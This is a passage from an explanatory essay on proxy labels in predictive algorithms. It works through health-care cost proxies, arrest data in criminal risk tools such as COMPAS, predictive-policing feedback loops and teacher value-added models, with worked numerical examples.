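Two proxies that show different gaps between two groups can't both be right. If they show the same gap, as test scores and first-year college grades roughly did, either both are right or both are wrong by the same amount, perhaps for the same reason. For example, total cost and the number of specialist appointments would identify nearly the same patients as needing care, because missed appointments lower both.

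A blood test is more informative than a diagnosis. Someone has to order the test, so access affects which patients have a result. But once the laboratory has the sample, the HbA1c value doesn't depend on how often the patient saw a specialist or what the insurer paid. The finding that Black patients were sicker at equal scores is based on both diagnoses and body measurements. This makes it much more secure than a comparison of diagnoses alone, because both would have to be wrong in the same direction for it to be false.

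*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) briefly describes a systematic version of this idea from psychology. Researchers measure several traits, each by several methods, and two measures of the same trait should agree better than measures of different traits that share a method. A hospital could apply this to diabetes and kidney disease, using diagnosis codes and laboratory values for each. If the diabetes codes correlated more strongly with the kidney codes than with blood sugar, the codes would largely be measuring how often patients see a doctor.

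Coston's own method is for cases with only one measure of the unwanted quantity. The analyst names one or more acceptable outcomes and one that the model should not predict, then tests whether the model's average loss is lower for every acceptable outcome than for the unwanted one. For example, a tool for diagnosing depression should predict depression better than chronic pain. For the care programmes, the acceptable outcomes could be uncontrolled blood pressure and a severe flare-up, and the unwanted one high spending. Passing the test is some evidence in the model's favour, but failing it is inconclusive. Somebody must still decide which proxies are acceptable, and a model can pass while underestimating one group's needs.

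### Label choice since 2025

Recent proposals build such comparisons into the evaluation of clinical software. *RISED* (2026), a framework for testing high-stakes systems before use, requires a measure of clinical need that meets three conditions. It must not be derived from the training label or from the features used to construct that label, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than use of services, and it must come from outside the model's input data. By this standard, chronic conditions are a poor check on a model trained to predict chronic conditions, but laboratory results would qualify if they were not among its inputs.

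The framework then requires a rank correlation of at least 0.70 between the model's scores and the measure of need, and no group's scores may be off by more than 10 percentage points on average. If switching to another measure changes the verdict, the health system is supposed to obtain a more independent one, but the disagreement does not automatically stop the model from being used. The accompanying software prints a warning if someone tries to use the training label itself as the measure of need. This seems a sensible default, although the two thresholds are conventions and a hospital could reasonably set others.

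It is harder to say whether hospitals and vendors do anything like this. Liu and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most automated decision systems are still predictive models judged by their accuracy, with nobody accountable for whether they improve people's lives. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) found that work on bias in health care had concentrated on adjusting models and cut-offs, with few substantive efforts to correct the underlying data. Neither finding shows how many care programmes still select patients by predicted cost. A hospital can check whether its own programme does by asking the vendor what the model's target variable is.

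Language models may make cost a more common target again, because they work with the outcome they are given. The health-care task in Zhang and Coston's experiment still had cost as the outcome, and used the synthetic dataset that Obermeyer and colleagues had published in place of their confidential records. Zhang and Coston focused on the effect of past decisions partly because, unlike proxy error, it has a concrete remedy. In this task, the remedy is to leave out the enrolled patients, who make up about 0.9 per cent of the records. The remaining records still use cost as the outcome, even for patients who went without care they needed.

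## Criminal justice: arrests recorded in place of offences

A hospital can check its bills against blood tests, but a court has no comparable way to check arrest data, because people who commit crimes try to leave no record of them. Judges and parole boards still want to know who is likely to offend when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial or a prisoner before the end of a sentence. They may consult a risk score, which a developer has usually built from police and court files.

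For a typical tool used before trial, the six questions have these answers:

1. Ideal quality: whether the defendant will commit an offence if released.
2. Recorded inputs: age, past arrests and convictions, and sometimes answers to a questionnaire.
3. Recorded outcome: a new arrest, charge or conviction within a set period, known only for defendants whom a judge released.
4. Assumed link: an offence is equally likely to lead to an arrest whoever commits it and wherever it happens, which is "what you see is what you get" applied to policing.
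5. Decision: release, bail or detention.
6. What could show the link to be wrong: police reports of crimes that led to no arrest, surveys of victims, and studies in which people report their own offences.

### Two districts with the same offence rate

If police never arrest innocent people, and nobody commits more than one offence, then

P(arrest) = P(offence) × P(arrest | offence).

The judge wants to know how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but the data record only arrests, which also depend on how likely police are to catch an offender. Suppose that 30 per cent of released defendants reoffend in each of two districts, North and South. Police arrest half of the offenders in North and a quarter in South, so the recorded rates are 15 per cent and 7.5 per cent. A model that has the district as an input will predict twice the risk for defendants from North, although the whole difference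 comes from policing. A judge who detained everyone with a predicted risk above 10 per cent would jail all the defendants from North and release all those from South.

Policing can also hide a real difference in reoffending. If 40 per cent of defendants in South reoffended, their recorded rate would be 10 per cent, and South would still look safer than North.

The distortion is largest for people who offend rarely, because frequent offenders are likely to be arrested at least once in either area. Someone who commits ten offences, each with an independent chance of arrest, has a 99.9 per cent chance of at least one arrest in North and 94 per cent in South. Wrongful arrests add a further error. If police in North arrested 2 per cent of the people who had done nothing, the recorded rate there would rise by 1.4 percentage points. Using convictions as the label would remove some wrongful arrests,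 but the recorded rate would then also depend on the chance that an arrest ends in a conviction, which may differ between groups too.

### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, called such software biased against Black people. Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS, rejected the charge.

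For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from Broward County, Florida, which used COMPAS mainly to decide on release before trial. They kept the 11,757 people scored at that stage and looked up their later court records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending, but left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing a hearing. To calculate error rates, they treated every score above 4 as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

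| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Score above 4, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Score of 4 or below, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| New arrest, among those with a score above 4 | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica based its accusation on the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who were not arrested again were about twice as likely as white ones to have had a high score, and white defendants who were arrested again were much more likely than Black ones to have had a low score.

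Northpointe, now called equivant, relied on the last row. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company argued that COMPAS had "predictive parity", meaning that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Other critics of the investigation checked calibration, which applies the same idea to each score separately. Among people with a score of 7, for example, the same share of each group should go on to reoffend. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that COMPAS roughly met both standards in the Broward data, though it met predictive parity only for cut-offs of 4 or higher.

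The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important error in how the reporters assembled the two-year data, which many researchers have reused.

### Why the two standards conflict

Chouldechova showed that the imbalance in the errors follows from predictive parity if one group has more new arrests than the other. Let p be the share of a group with a new arrest, and let PPV be the share of its high scorers with one. FPR is the share of people without a new arrest who had a high score, and FNR is the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score. These four quantities always satisfy

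FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a tool had a PPV of 60 per cent and an FNR of 40 per cent in both groups. With the Broward rates of 51 and 39 per cent, the FPR would be 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white defendants. Changing the scoring formula could remove this difference only if it made the PPVs or FNRs unequal, or made the tool perfect.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cut-off. They considered three conditions:

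- the scores are calibrated within each group;
- people who turn out to reoffend have the same average score in both groups;
- people who turn out not to reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group has the outcome. If all three hold approximately, prediction must be nearly perfect or the base rates nearly equal.

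So both sides had described COMPAS correctly, and the dispute was about which standard matters. There are good reasons for each. A judge needs a score of 7 to mean the same thing for every defendant, or there would be a reason to consider race when interpreting it. But Chouldechova also showed that if high scorers receive harsher penalties, then among people who would not have reoffended, the group with the higher false positive rate is treated more harshly on average. This doesn't apply if a high score brings help, such as drug treatment, instead of a penalty.

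### Both sides counted arrests

According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, which ProPublica quotes, the score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense within two years". ProPublica's reporters used new arrests to measure reoffending, and Northpointe had also used arrests in its 2009 validation study. Neither had records of offences that did not lead to an arrest, so both assumed that arrests were an adequate substitute for offences.

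The assumption affects every figure in the table. Some people in the third row, whom the analysis counts as wrongly rated, may have reoffended without getting caught. The base rates may be wrong too. The share of people with a new arrest was 1.31 times as high among Black defendants as among white ones. If Black reoffenders were also 1.31 times as likely to be arrested as white reoffenders, the two groups reoffended equally often, and the exception for equal base rates would apply to offences. If white reoffenders were more likely to be arrested, the true difference was larger than the recorded one.

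A risk score can be perfectly calibrated for arrests and still be unfair to Black defendants as a measure of offending. Suppose that 40 per cent of the people with a certain score are rearrested in both groups, and that the chance of arrest, to use invented figures, is 80 per cent for Black reoffenders and 61 per cent for white reoffenders. Then 50 per cent of the Black defendants with this score reoffended, compared with 66 per cent of the white defendants. A law article, *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), attributes the problem to the human decision to use rearrest as a proxy. That seems right, although a court that stopped using arrests would need another label, and the alternatives also come from police and court records.

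### How often an offence leads to an arrest

Police files include crimes for which nobody was arrested, often with a description of the offender. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) used such files from 16 American states for 2007 to 2016. They restricted the data to violent crimes with one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or white, which left about 3.5 million incidents. The table shows how many led to an arrest.

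| Offence | Incidents | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

For every type of offence, police arrested a larger share of the white offenders than of the Black offenders. Many critics of risk scores would expect the opposite. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes happened. In Memphis, 26 per cent of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89 per cent of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54 per cent led to an arrest, and 57 per cent of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. These figures are close to the invented ones for South and North.

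Fogliato and colleagues infer that a tool trained on arrests from both cities would underestimate the risk of reoffending for the kind of defendant more common in Memphis. This error would favour those defendants, many of whom would be Black, before a judge, but disadvantage their victims. Most victims of assaults by Black offenders are also Black.

The researchers suggest that arrest rates may be low in places with many Black offenders because police put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or because residents who distrust the police are less willing to help an investigation. Police departments may also differ in how they record crimes. The data cannot separate these explanations. The researchers tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race with a regression, but the direction of the estimated effect changed with the sample of crimes, so they warn against reading much into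 any single estimate.

Some criminologists regard arrests for violent crime as a nearly racially unbiased measure of offending. As Fogliato and colleagues report, they point out that the racial mix of arrested people roughly matches that of the offenders victims describe in surveys, and that police have little discretion in violent cases. This defence is fairly strong for comparisons between racial averages, especially for murder and rape. It is much weaker for individual defendants, because two groups can have the same average chance of arrest even when that chance varies widely between cities. Arrest rates can also be low even when they are equal across races. Only about a quarter of rapes in the data led to an arrest, so a tool trained on arrests will underestimate how often sex offenders reoffend relative to people who commit aggravated assault.

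All these rates are probably too high, because they leave out crimes that police never heard of. In a national survey for 2019, victims had reported about two in five violent crimes to police. If the same share of simple assaults were reported in Nashville, roughly 22 per cent of all simple assaults there would lead to an arrest.

Police find many drug and traffic offences themselves, so where they look matters more. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a Seattle study that used surveys and field observation to estimate who delivered drugs. Because police concentrated on certain areas, they arrested Black people who delivered drugs more often than white people who did. Another study cited in the paper measured driving speeds from the movement of mobile phones and found that police in some neighbourhoods wrote more speeding tickets for the same amount of speeding. A tool that predicts any new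 arrest combines these offences with violent ones, so its errors may favour a group for one type of crime and harm it for another.

The gap between recorded and actual behaviour is probably smallest for failure to appear in court, because the court observes absences directly, wherever the defendant lives. For this reason, *Man and machine* (2026), a review of artificial intelligence in judicial decisions, puts more confidence in studies that use this outcome than in those that use rearrest. A judge who is worried about public safety still needs to consider rearrest.

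### When an extra input makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues showed that giving a model data on where each defendant lives can make its predictions of offending worse, even as its predictions of arrest improve. A developer might want to include this data because the chance of arrest varies so much between places.

Suppose the two districts, North and South, have 1,000 people each. In each district, the same 300 people offend every year and the other 700 never do. After the first year, police have arrested 150 offenders in North and 75 in South. The table shows what happens in the second year to people with no arrest on their record.

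| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| People without a record | 850 | 925 |
| Offenders among them | 150 | 225 |
| Share who offend in the second year | 17.6% | 24.3% |
| Share whom police arrest in the second year | 8.8% | 6.1% |

A clean record is better evidence of innocence in North, where police catch more offenders. So among people without a record, those in South are more likely to offend, but those in North are more likely to be arrested. A model trained to predict arrests will therefore rank the two groups' risk of offending in the wrong order if it uses district as an input. Without the district, it treats them alike, which is a smaller error.

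The general result compares two models trained on the label Y. One predicts m(X) from the inputs X, and the other predicts m(X, Z) from X and an additional input Z. With Y∗ again standing for the true outcome, adding Z changes the average squared error against Y∗ by

E[Var(m(X, Z) | X)] − 2 E[Cov(m(X, Z), Y∗ | X)].

The first term is positive whenever Z changes any predictions, so adding Z helps only if the second term is larger. This requires the changes to point towards the true outcome strongly enough. If they point away from it or are unrelated to it, adding Z always does harm. In the simplest cases, a designer should therefore leave out an input whose correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. This rule does not catch every harmful input, because one with a weak correlation in the right direction can also do harm.

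In the example, adding the district raises the average squared error against offending only slightly, from 0.203 to 0.205. The conclusion also depends on the districts having equal numbers of offenders. If South had only 150 offenders, their share among people without a record there would be 11.7 per cent, lower than in North, and leaving the district out would no longer follow from the rule.

To test the result on real cases, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues used 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model predicted rearrest from age and the number of past arrests, and the other also used an indicator for arrests in heavily policed areas. The rearrests came from the data, but the researchers had to simulate the offences. They assumed that the chance of offending depended on age, past arrests and area, with a number ρ for the effect of the area, and repeated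 the comparison for many values of ρ. The smaller model ranked people better by their simulated offences when ρ was negative, meaning that among people of the same age and record, those from heavily policed areas offended less. The larger model did better when ρ was clearly positive.

This test shows how much depends on ρ, but not what ρ is in that county or anywhere else. The researchers got stronger evidence from a second test, which used the health care data of Obermeyer and colleagues. Those data include chronic conditions as well as costs. Both models were trained to predict costs, but the model that did not use past costs or demographic details identified more of the patients who later had at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had.

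A person's number of past arrests also depends on where they live, so leaving out the district does not remove its effect on the other inputs. Without the number of past arrests, a tool would lose much of its ability to predict.

### Patrols that create their own records

So far, the chance of arrest in each district has been fixed, but it can also change in response to the predictions, because some police departments use software to decide where to patrol. The best-known product, PredPol, borrows a model of earthquake aftershocks. Each recorded crime raises the forecast for the same area, and the effect fades over time. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats the objection that seismographs are everywhere and record earthquakes wherever they happen, while police officers are only in some places and record more crime there.

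Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this process with an urn of coloured balls. A red ball stands for a past incident in region A and a black ball for one in region B. Each day, the department draws a ball, sends its only officer to the matching region, and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour. The aim is to send each region a share of patrols equal to its share of crime, though this is a choice a department could dispute.

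Even if both regions have the same crime rate, the urn does not settle at an equal mixture of colours. Its long-run mixture is random and depends on the balls it started with. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to end up with any mixture. One that starts with 600 red and 400 black balls will stay close to 60 per cent red, so the imbalance in the old records persists and the new records seem to confirm it.

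If the rates differ at all, the region with more crime eventually gets every patrol. With a rate of 10 per cent in A and 11 per cent in B, B should get 52.4 per cent of patrols, but its share in the urn tends towards 100 per cent. This can take a very long time. At these rates, the ratio of A's balls to B's shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of B's balls raised to the power of −1/11. Starting from one ball each, the officer would have to discover around a hundred billion crimes before the ratio fell to one in ten. For regions this similar, the first result is the more realistic worry.

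Larger differences between regions have faster effects. Ensign and colleagues simulated 1,000 days using the estimates of drug use in Oakland that Lum and Isaac had used in 2016 to show that PredPol would keep sending police back to the same neighbourhoods. This version of the urn model also gradually discarded old incidents. The region with the most recorded crime, when paired with the region in second place, should have received 56.7 per cent of the patrols but ended up with all of them.

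Residents also report crimes, and these reports do not depend on where the officer went. If the urn gives reported and discovered crimes equal weight, and residents report crime at its true rate, the paper's formula puts B's long-run share at 53.6 per cent in the example with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, close to the correct 52.4. So the runaway effect is mainly a danger for offences that hardly anyone reports, such as drug use. However, PredPol itself still seemed prone to feedback in the paper's simulations, even when they included many reported crimes.

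They propose filtering the software's data without changing the software. When the officer discovers a crime in one region, the department keeps the record with a probability equal to the other region's share of patrols. Suppose A receives 90 per cent of the patrols and B receives 10, and both have the crime rate λ. The chance of adding a record on a given day is 0.9 × λ × 0.1 for A and 0.1 × λ × 0.9 for B, so equal crime rates give equal chances. Reported crimes don't need this filter. With this change, the urn settled on the correct shares, and PredPol's forecasts fluctuated around them with a lot of noise.

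The correction assumes that an officer who visits a region discovers crime at its true rate. If officers search people more readily in region A than in region B, it removes the effect of the number of patrols but not the effect of the additional searches. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that the correction might fail without this assumption, and they worked out the method for only two regions.

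More recent simulations suggest that the loop does not always increase disparities. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compared three systems on data from Baltimore. Racial disparities in police attention grew over time in most scenarios. In the exceptions, attention had shifted from neighbourhoods of one race towards those of another, and the researchers suspect that the disparity would have grown again in a longer simulation. *FairSense* (2025) offers a more general way to simulate such loops over long periods, with predictive policing as one of its cases. A department could use it before buying a system, but the results would still depend on what the simulation assumes about unrecorded crime.

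### What current tools predict

Risk assessment tools still differ in the recorded outcome they use. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) contrasts COMPAS, which uses rearrest, with RisCanvi, which uses return to prison and has been in use in Catalonia's prisons since 2009. A return to prison is stronger evidence of a new crime than an arrest, since a court has usually examined the case, but it does not always mean that the person committed one. The European Union's AI Act classes such tools as high-risk and requires their providers to reduce the danger of feedback loops.

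The Public Safety Assessment, a prominent American pretrial tool, predicts three outcomes: new criminal activity, new violent criminal activity and failure to appear. *Triage Score* (2026) uses a randomized experiment in Utah, in which some judges saw the tool's scores when deciding on release and others did not. None of the three outcomes can occur while the defendant is in jail, so the experiment can show how the scores affect decisions and recorded outcomes, but it can't directly show what a detained person would have done if released. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, describe how modellers can fill this gap by assuming that, if judges never released a certain type of defendant, all defendants of that type would have offended. They call this assumption convenient but unlikely to be true. They also note that a court can add options to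 the decision space. Someone who might miss a hearing may need only a text message or a lift, but neither is an option if the tool's output leads straight to release or detention.

Another recent approach estimates the missing outcome. *COMBO and COMMA* (2025) applies a statistical model to defendants in Prince William County, Virginia, from 2016 to 2019. The model treats the state risk tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as imperfect signs of "pretrial failure", meaning a missed trial date or a new offence, and allows the errors in each to depend on race. Making assumptions about these errors explicit is better than ignoring them, but the judge and the tool may share mistakes, since both may rely on the same arrest record.

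Prisons are also adopting risk scores. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that Michigan planned to start testing a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026. Officials expect it to predict future violence about 30 per cent more accurately, but their announcement does not explain how they calculated this. The calculation matters because the security level helps determine how closely staff watch a prisoner. If the system counts the incidents that staff record, a prisoner placed at a higher level may have more incidents recorded for the same behaviour, and these would then appear to justify that level at the next review.

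## Schools: teacher competence inferred from pupils' test scores

Schools have no record of how well their teachers teach, not even one as poor as the arrest records that courts' risk tools use to stand in for offences. Many American school districts have therefore used value-added models, which predict each pupil's test score and credit the teacher with the difference between the actual score and the prediction. Competence is defined as this difference, so the data contain no label for it.

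Bitler, Corcoran and colleagues (2021), in *Teacher Effects on Student Achievement and Height*, explain part of the appeal. A district can calculate value-added centrally from records it already has, while sending trained observers into every classroom is expensive. The six questions have these answers:

1. Ideal quality: a teacher's competence, understood as how much pupils learn because of that teacher.
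2. Recorded inputs: pupils' earlier test scores, some personal details, and a list of who taught whom.
3. Recorded outcome: pupils' scores at the end of the year.
4. Assumed link: given the inputs, pupils are assigned to teachers as if at random, and the test covers what teachers ought to teach.
5. Decision: bonuses, contract renewals and dismissals.
6. What could show the link to be wrong: an apparent effect of teachers on something they cannot influence, or a random assignment of classes.

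### From test scores to a teacher's score

The basic model for pupil i, teacher j and year t is

Y(i, t) = αY(i, t − 1) + βX(i, t) + u(j) + e(i, t).

Y is the test score, and X is recorded details about the pupil, such as age, special education and eligibility for free school meals. u is the teacher's effect, and e is everything else that affected the score. The district estimates α and β from all its pupils, predicts each score without the teacher's effect, and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. The average difference for a teacher's pupils is the raw estimate of u.

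Suppose the best prediction in some district is 20 points plus 0.8 times last year's score. Two teachers, Adams and Baker, have three pupils each.

| Teacher | Last year's scores | Predicted scores | Actual scores | Remainders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | 40, 50, 60 | 52, 60, 68 | 55, 64, 70 | +3, +4, +2 |
| Baker | 70, 80, 90 | 76, 84, 92 | 75, 82, 92 | −1, −2, 0 |

Baker's pupils average 83 and Adams's average 63, but Adams has a value-added score of +3 and Baker has −1. The method is designed so that teaching weaker pupils doesn't lower Adams's rating.

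Suppose the parents of Adams's pupils had all hired a tutor who raised their scores by 4 points. Adams's own contribution would then be −1, the same as Baker's, but the table would not change. To treat the remainder as competence, the district has to assume that e averages zero for every teacher's pupils once the model accounts for earlier scores and other details. This assumption can still hold if a principal sends all the strong pupils to Baker, as long as last year's scores record their strength. It fails if the principal also uses information missing from the data, such as which parents will help with homework.

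Commercial systems add further assumptions. EVAAS, a widely used system from the software company SAS, uses the model that Jacobs and Wallach describe as adding up teachers' contributions. In this model, earlier teachers' effects carry over at full strength, so 5 points gained in the fourth grade are still 5 points in the sixth. The system also treats every teacher as average until the evidence indicates otherwise.

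### Effects on last year's scores

In 2010 the economist Jesse Rothstein published a paper that used the order of events to test the assumption. A fifth-grade teacher cannot change what pupils learned in the fourth grade. If fifth-grade teachers nevertheless appear to affect fourth-grade gains in a value-added model, pupils must have been sorted in a way the model does not account for.

Rothstein found large effects of this kind in data from North Carolina. Pupils' fourth-grade gains varied almost as much between their fifth-grade classrooms as their fifth-grade gains did. This matters because unusual gains tend not to last. A pupil whose fourth-grade gain was one standard deviation above average could be expected to gain about 0.4 standard deviations less than average the next year. A model that rates teachers by gains alone would attribute that shortfall to the fifth-grade teacher.

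Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the "Rothstein Test"*, accept that the Rothstein test detects sorting but dispute that it proves bias. Suppose a principal gives Baker every pupil with a fourth-grade score above 65 and uses no other information. Pupils with high fourth-grade scores will, on average, also have gained more during the fourth grade, so Baker will seem to have affected those gains. But the model controls for the fourth-grade score, so Baker's value-added is not biased.

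Rothstein's results also suggest that sorting on recorded scores caused little bias, because controlling for scores from two years earlier hardly changed the estimates. Rothstein later wrote that the findings were "neither necessary nor sufficient for there to be bias". The worry was that schools that sort pupils by past gains may also sort them by things nobody records.

### Effects on height

Bitler and colleagues put pupils' height, which teachers cannot influence, into ordinary value-added models in place of test scores. New York City measures its pupils' height each year as part of a fitness check, and the researchers had these measurements for more than 360,000 fourth and fifth graders between 2007 and 2010.

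The estimated effects were large. Moving a fourth-grader to a teacher one standard deviation higher in "value-added" for height appeared to add 0.22 standard deviations to the child's height, or about two thirds of an inch. The corresponding effects were 0.29 in mathematics and 0.26 in English. Comparing teachers only within the same school reduced the estimated effect on height to between 0.16 and 0.17. A national sample of younger children showed a similar pattern.

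The evidence suggests that teachers' apparent effects on height do not arise because schools send growing children to particular teachers. More than 60 per cent of schools grouped pupils into classes by earlier mathematics scores, but only about 10 per cent seemed to group them by height. A teacher's effect on height in one year also did not predict the same teacher's effect on height in the next, while effects on mathematics persisted.

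Chance differences between pupils explain only a small part of the result. When the researchers randomly reassigned pupils to teachers 499 times, the average effect on height in one version of the model was 0.05. Most of the rest seems to come from influences on a whole class in a single year, such as a badly placed measuring scale. If the data include only one class per teacher, the model cannot separate these influences from the teacher's own effect.

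With several years of data, a model can add a separate term for the class. When this was done, the effect on height fell to zero in most versions and to no more than chance would produce in the others. The effects on mathematics and English shrank but remained, at between 0.09 and 0.20. The height test therefore discredits a common way of calculating the scores, but not the method itself. It is also a weak test for the bias that worried Rothstein, because schools rarely sort pupils by height. A model could pass it and still attribute the effects of sorting by ability to good teaching.

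### Random assignment and teachers who change schools

An experiment can test for that bias directly. In one that Thomas Kane and Douglas Staiger published in 2008, schools in Los Angeles assigned classes to teachers at random. The researchers had already calculated the teachers' value-added from ordinary years. Those scores predicted the results of the random classes well on average, which they should have failed to do if they had reflected sorting. A larger project in 2013 reached the same conclusion.

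Both experiments compared teachers within schools, and not every school or pupil followed the assignment. Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, note that the results were too imprecise to rule out bias of up to 50 per cent in some cases. They looked for a more precise test in a large urban district's records, with about 18 million test scores from 1989 to 2009.

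They studied how a grade's average score changes when teachers join or leave. Suppose a school has four equally large fourth-grade classes, and a teacher with a value-added of 0.2 standard deviations leaves. If an average teacher takes over, the fourth grade's average score should fall by 0.2/4, or 0.05 standard deviations. Because the comparison covers the whole grade, it does not depend on how the principal assigns pupils to teachers within that grade. The researchers calculated value-added from other years, so that one class's unusually high scores could not affect both the predicted and the actual change.

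For each standard deviation of change predicted from teachers' value-added, pupils' actual scores changed by 0.974 standard deviations. Chetty and colleagues call the shortfall "forecast bias". They estimated it at 2.6 per cent, with an upper limit of 9.1 per cent on the 95 per cent confidence interval. Pupils' earlier scores were the essential control. Forecast bias was about 5 per cent in a model that controlled for little else, but 45 per cent in one with every control except earlier scores.

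This test itself assumes that staff changes do not coincide with changes in the pupils. *Revisiting the Impacts of Teachers* (Rothstein, 2016) reproduced the result in North Carolina but found that the two did coincide there. When a school's teachers improved, its new pupils tended to be better prepared too. After adjusting for this, Rothstein estimated that the variance of the bias was perhaps 10 to 35 per cent of the variance of teachers' true effects. In standard deviations, that is about a third to three fifths, which is a lot for a score that decides whether someone keeps a job. Rothstein published the criticism in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers* (2017). Chetty and colleagues replied that the bias was still small, and neither side thinks the scores are mostly bias.

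In a second paper, Chetty and colleagues examined whether these teachers do more than prepare pupils for tests. They linked the school records to tax returns and found that having a teacher one standard deviation better in value-added for a single grade raised pupils' earnings at age 28 by 1.3 per cent. Replacing a teacher from the bottom 5 per cent with an average one would add about $250,000 to the present value of a class's lifetime income, or $10,000 per pupil in a class of 25. Earnings are a more independent check than another test would be, because they do not depend on how a school marks its tests. Rothstein considers these long-run results sensitive to the choice of controls.

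### Right on average, wrong about many teachers

A forecast can be right for a group even when the individual scores in that group are mostly noise. This is how scores can predict adult earnings even though they come from models that also show effects on height.

The usual way to allow for noise is to "shrink" each raw estimate towards zero, the score of an average teacher. Bitler and colleagues give the multiplier as

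λ = σ²(u) / (σ²(u) + σ²(v) + σ²(e)/n),

where σ²(u) is the variance of teachers' lasting effects, σ²(v) the variance of influences on a whole class in one year, σ²(e) the variance between pupils and n the number of pupils. Suppose these variances are 0.02, 0.015 and 0.25, and a class has 25 pupils. The multiplier is then 0.02/0.045, or 0.44. Chetty and colleagues found a similar figure, 0.43, for how well one year's mathematics results predict the next year's in elementary schools. A teacher whose pupils beat their predictions by 0.30 should get a score of 0.13.

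A model without the class term counts σ²(v) as part of the teacher's effect. Its multiplier is 0.035/0.045, or 0.78, so the same teacher's estimated effect is 0.23. For height, σ²(u) is zero, so the correct multiplier is zero and every effect the simpler model estimates is an error.

Suppose a district calculates scores after one year with the correct multiplier, and effects and errors follow normal distributions. The lowest-scoring fifth of teachers then have scores that average −0.13, and so do their true effects, so a researcher who studies this group will find no forecast bias. But about one in eight of them is better than the average teacher, and a district that dismissed the whole group would dismiss those better teachers too.

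More data would help, since the multiplier rises to 0.71 with three classes instead of one. However, a new teacher does not have three years of results, and an average over several years gives little information about whether a teacher improved this year, which is what an annual review is for. Bitler and colleagues give this as one reason school districts rarely use the better model.

The favourable evidence may also not apply once jobs and bonuses depend on test scores. Chetty and colleagues warn that scores may then become less informative, because people change their behaviour. A teacher whose job is at risk has a reason to drill pupils in the test format, which may raise value-added without raising pupils' later earnings.

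### Houston's secret calculation

The Houston Independent School District used EVAAS scores to award bonuses and later to decide which teachers to dismiss. SAS treated its software as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and the district did not check them either. The teachers' union and several teachers sued in 2014.

In May 2017 a federal court in Texas allowed part of *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* to go to trial. Public employees who may lose their jobs have a constitutional right to fair procedure, and the court found that teachers who could not check their scores for mistakes might not have received it. It rejected the claim that using the scores was irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use imprecise methods. The court therefore did not decide whether EVAAS measures competence. The two sides settled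 that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers because of value-added scores that the teachers could not verify.

With access to the calculation, a teacher could have found a wrong class list or a mistyped score. But repeating the calculation correctly gives the same remainder, so it would not have revealed the tutor in the example of Adams and Baker. To detect an influence like the tutor's, the teachers would have needed evidence about how Houston's schools assigned pupils.

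Bitler and colleagues report that by the 2015–16 school year, 36 of the 46 states with new evaluation systems used value-added or a similar measure of pupils' growth. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which Congress passed in December 2015, lets states evaluate teachers without test scores, and some have since stopped requiring them. Value-added scores are still used in decisions about pay and retention as well as in research, according to Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* Texas, for example, gives districts extra money for highly rated teachers under a 2019 programme, and value-added is one of the growth measures a district may use for the ratings.

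### Looking for effects that should not exist

The tests with height and with earlier scores follow the same plan. A researcher applies the measure to something it should not detect and becomes suspicious of the measure if it detects something. Medical researchers do this when they give some patients a pill without an active ingredient. Economists do it when they check whether a law seems to have had an effect before it was passed.

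Passing such a test is good evidence only if a faulty measure would probably have failed it, which depends on the fault. The height test readily detects a model that mistakes a class's bad day for a bad teacher, but it could easily miss sorting by ability. The test with earlier scores detects sorting, even when the sorting is harmless.

The test that Coston published in January 2026, which came up above in connection with health care, applies this plan to predictive algorithms. Coston calls the unwanted outcome, such as race, "impermissible". Once the analyst has named the outcomes, the test has three steps:

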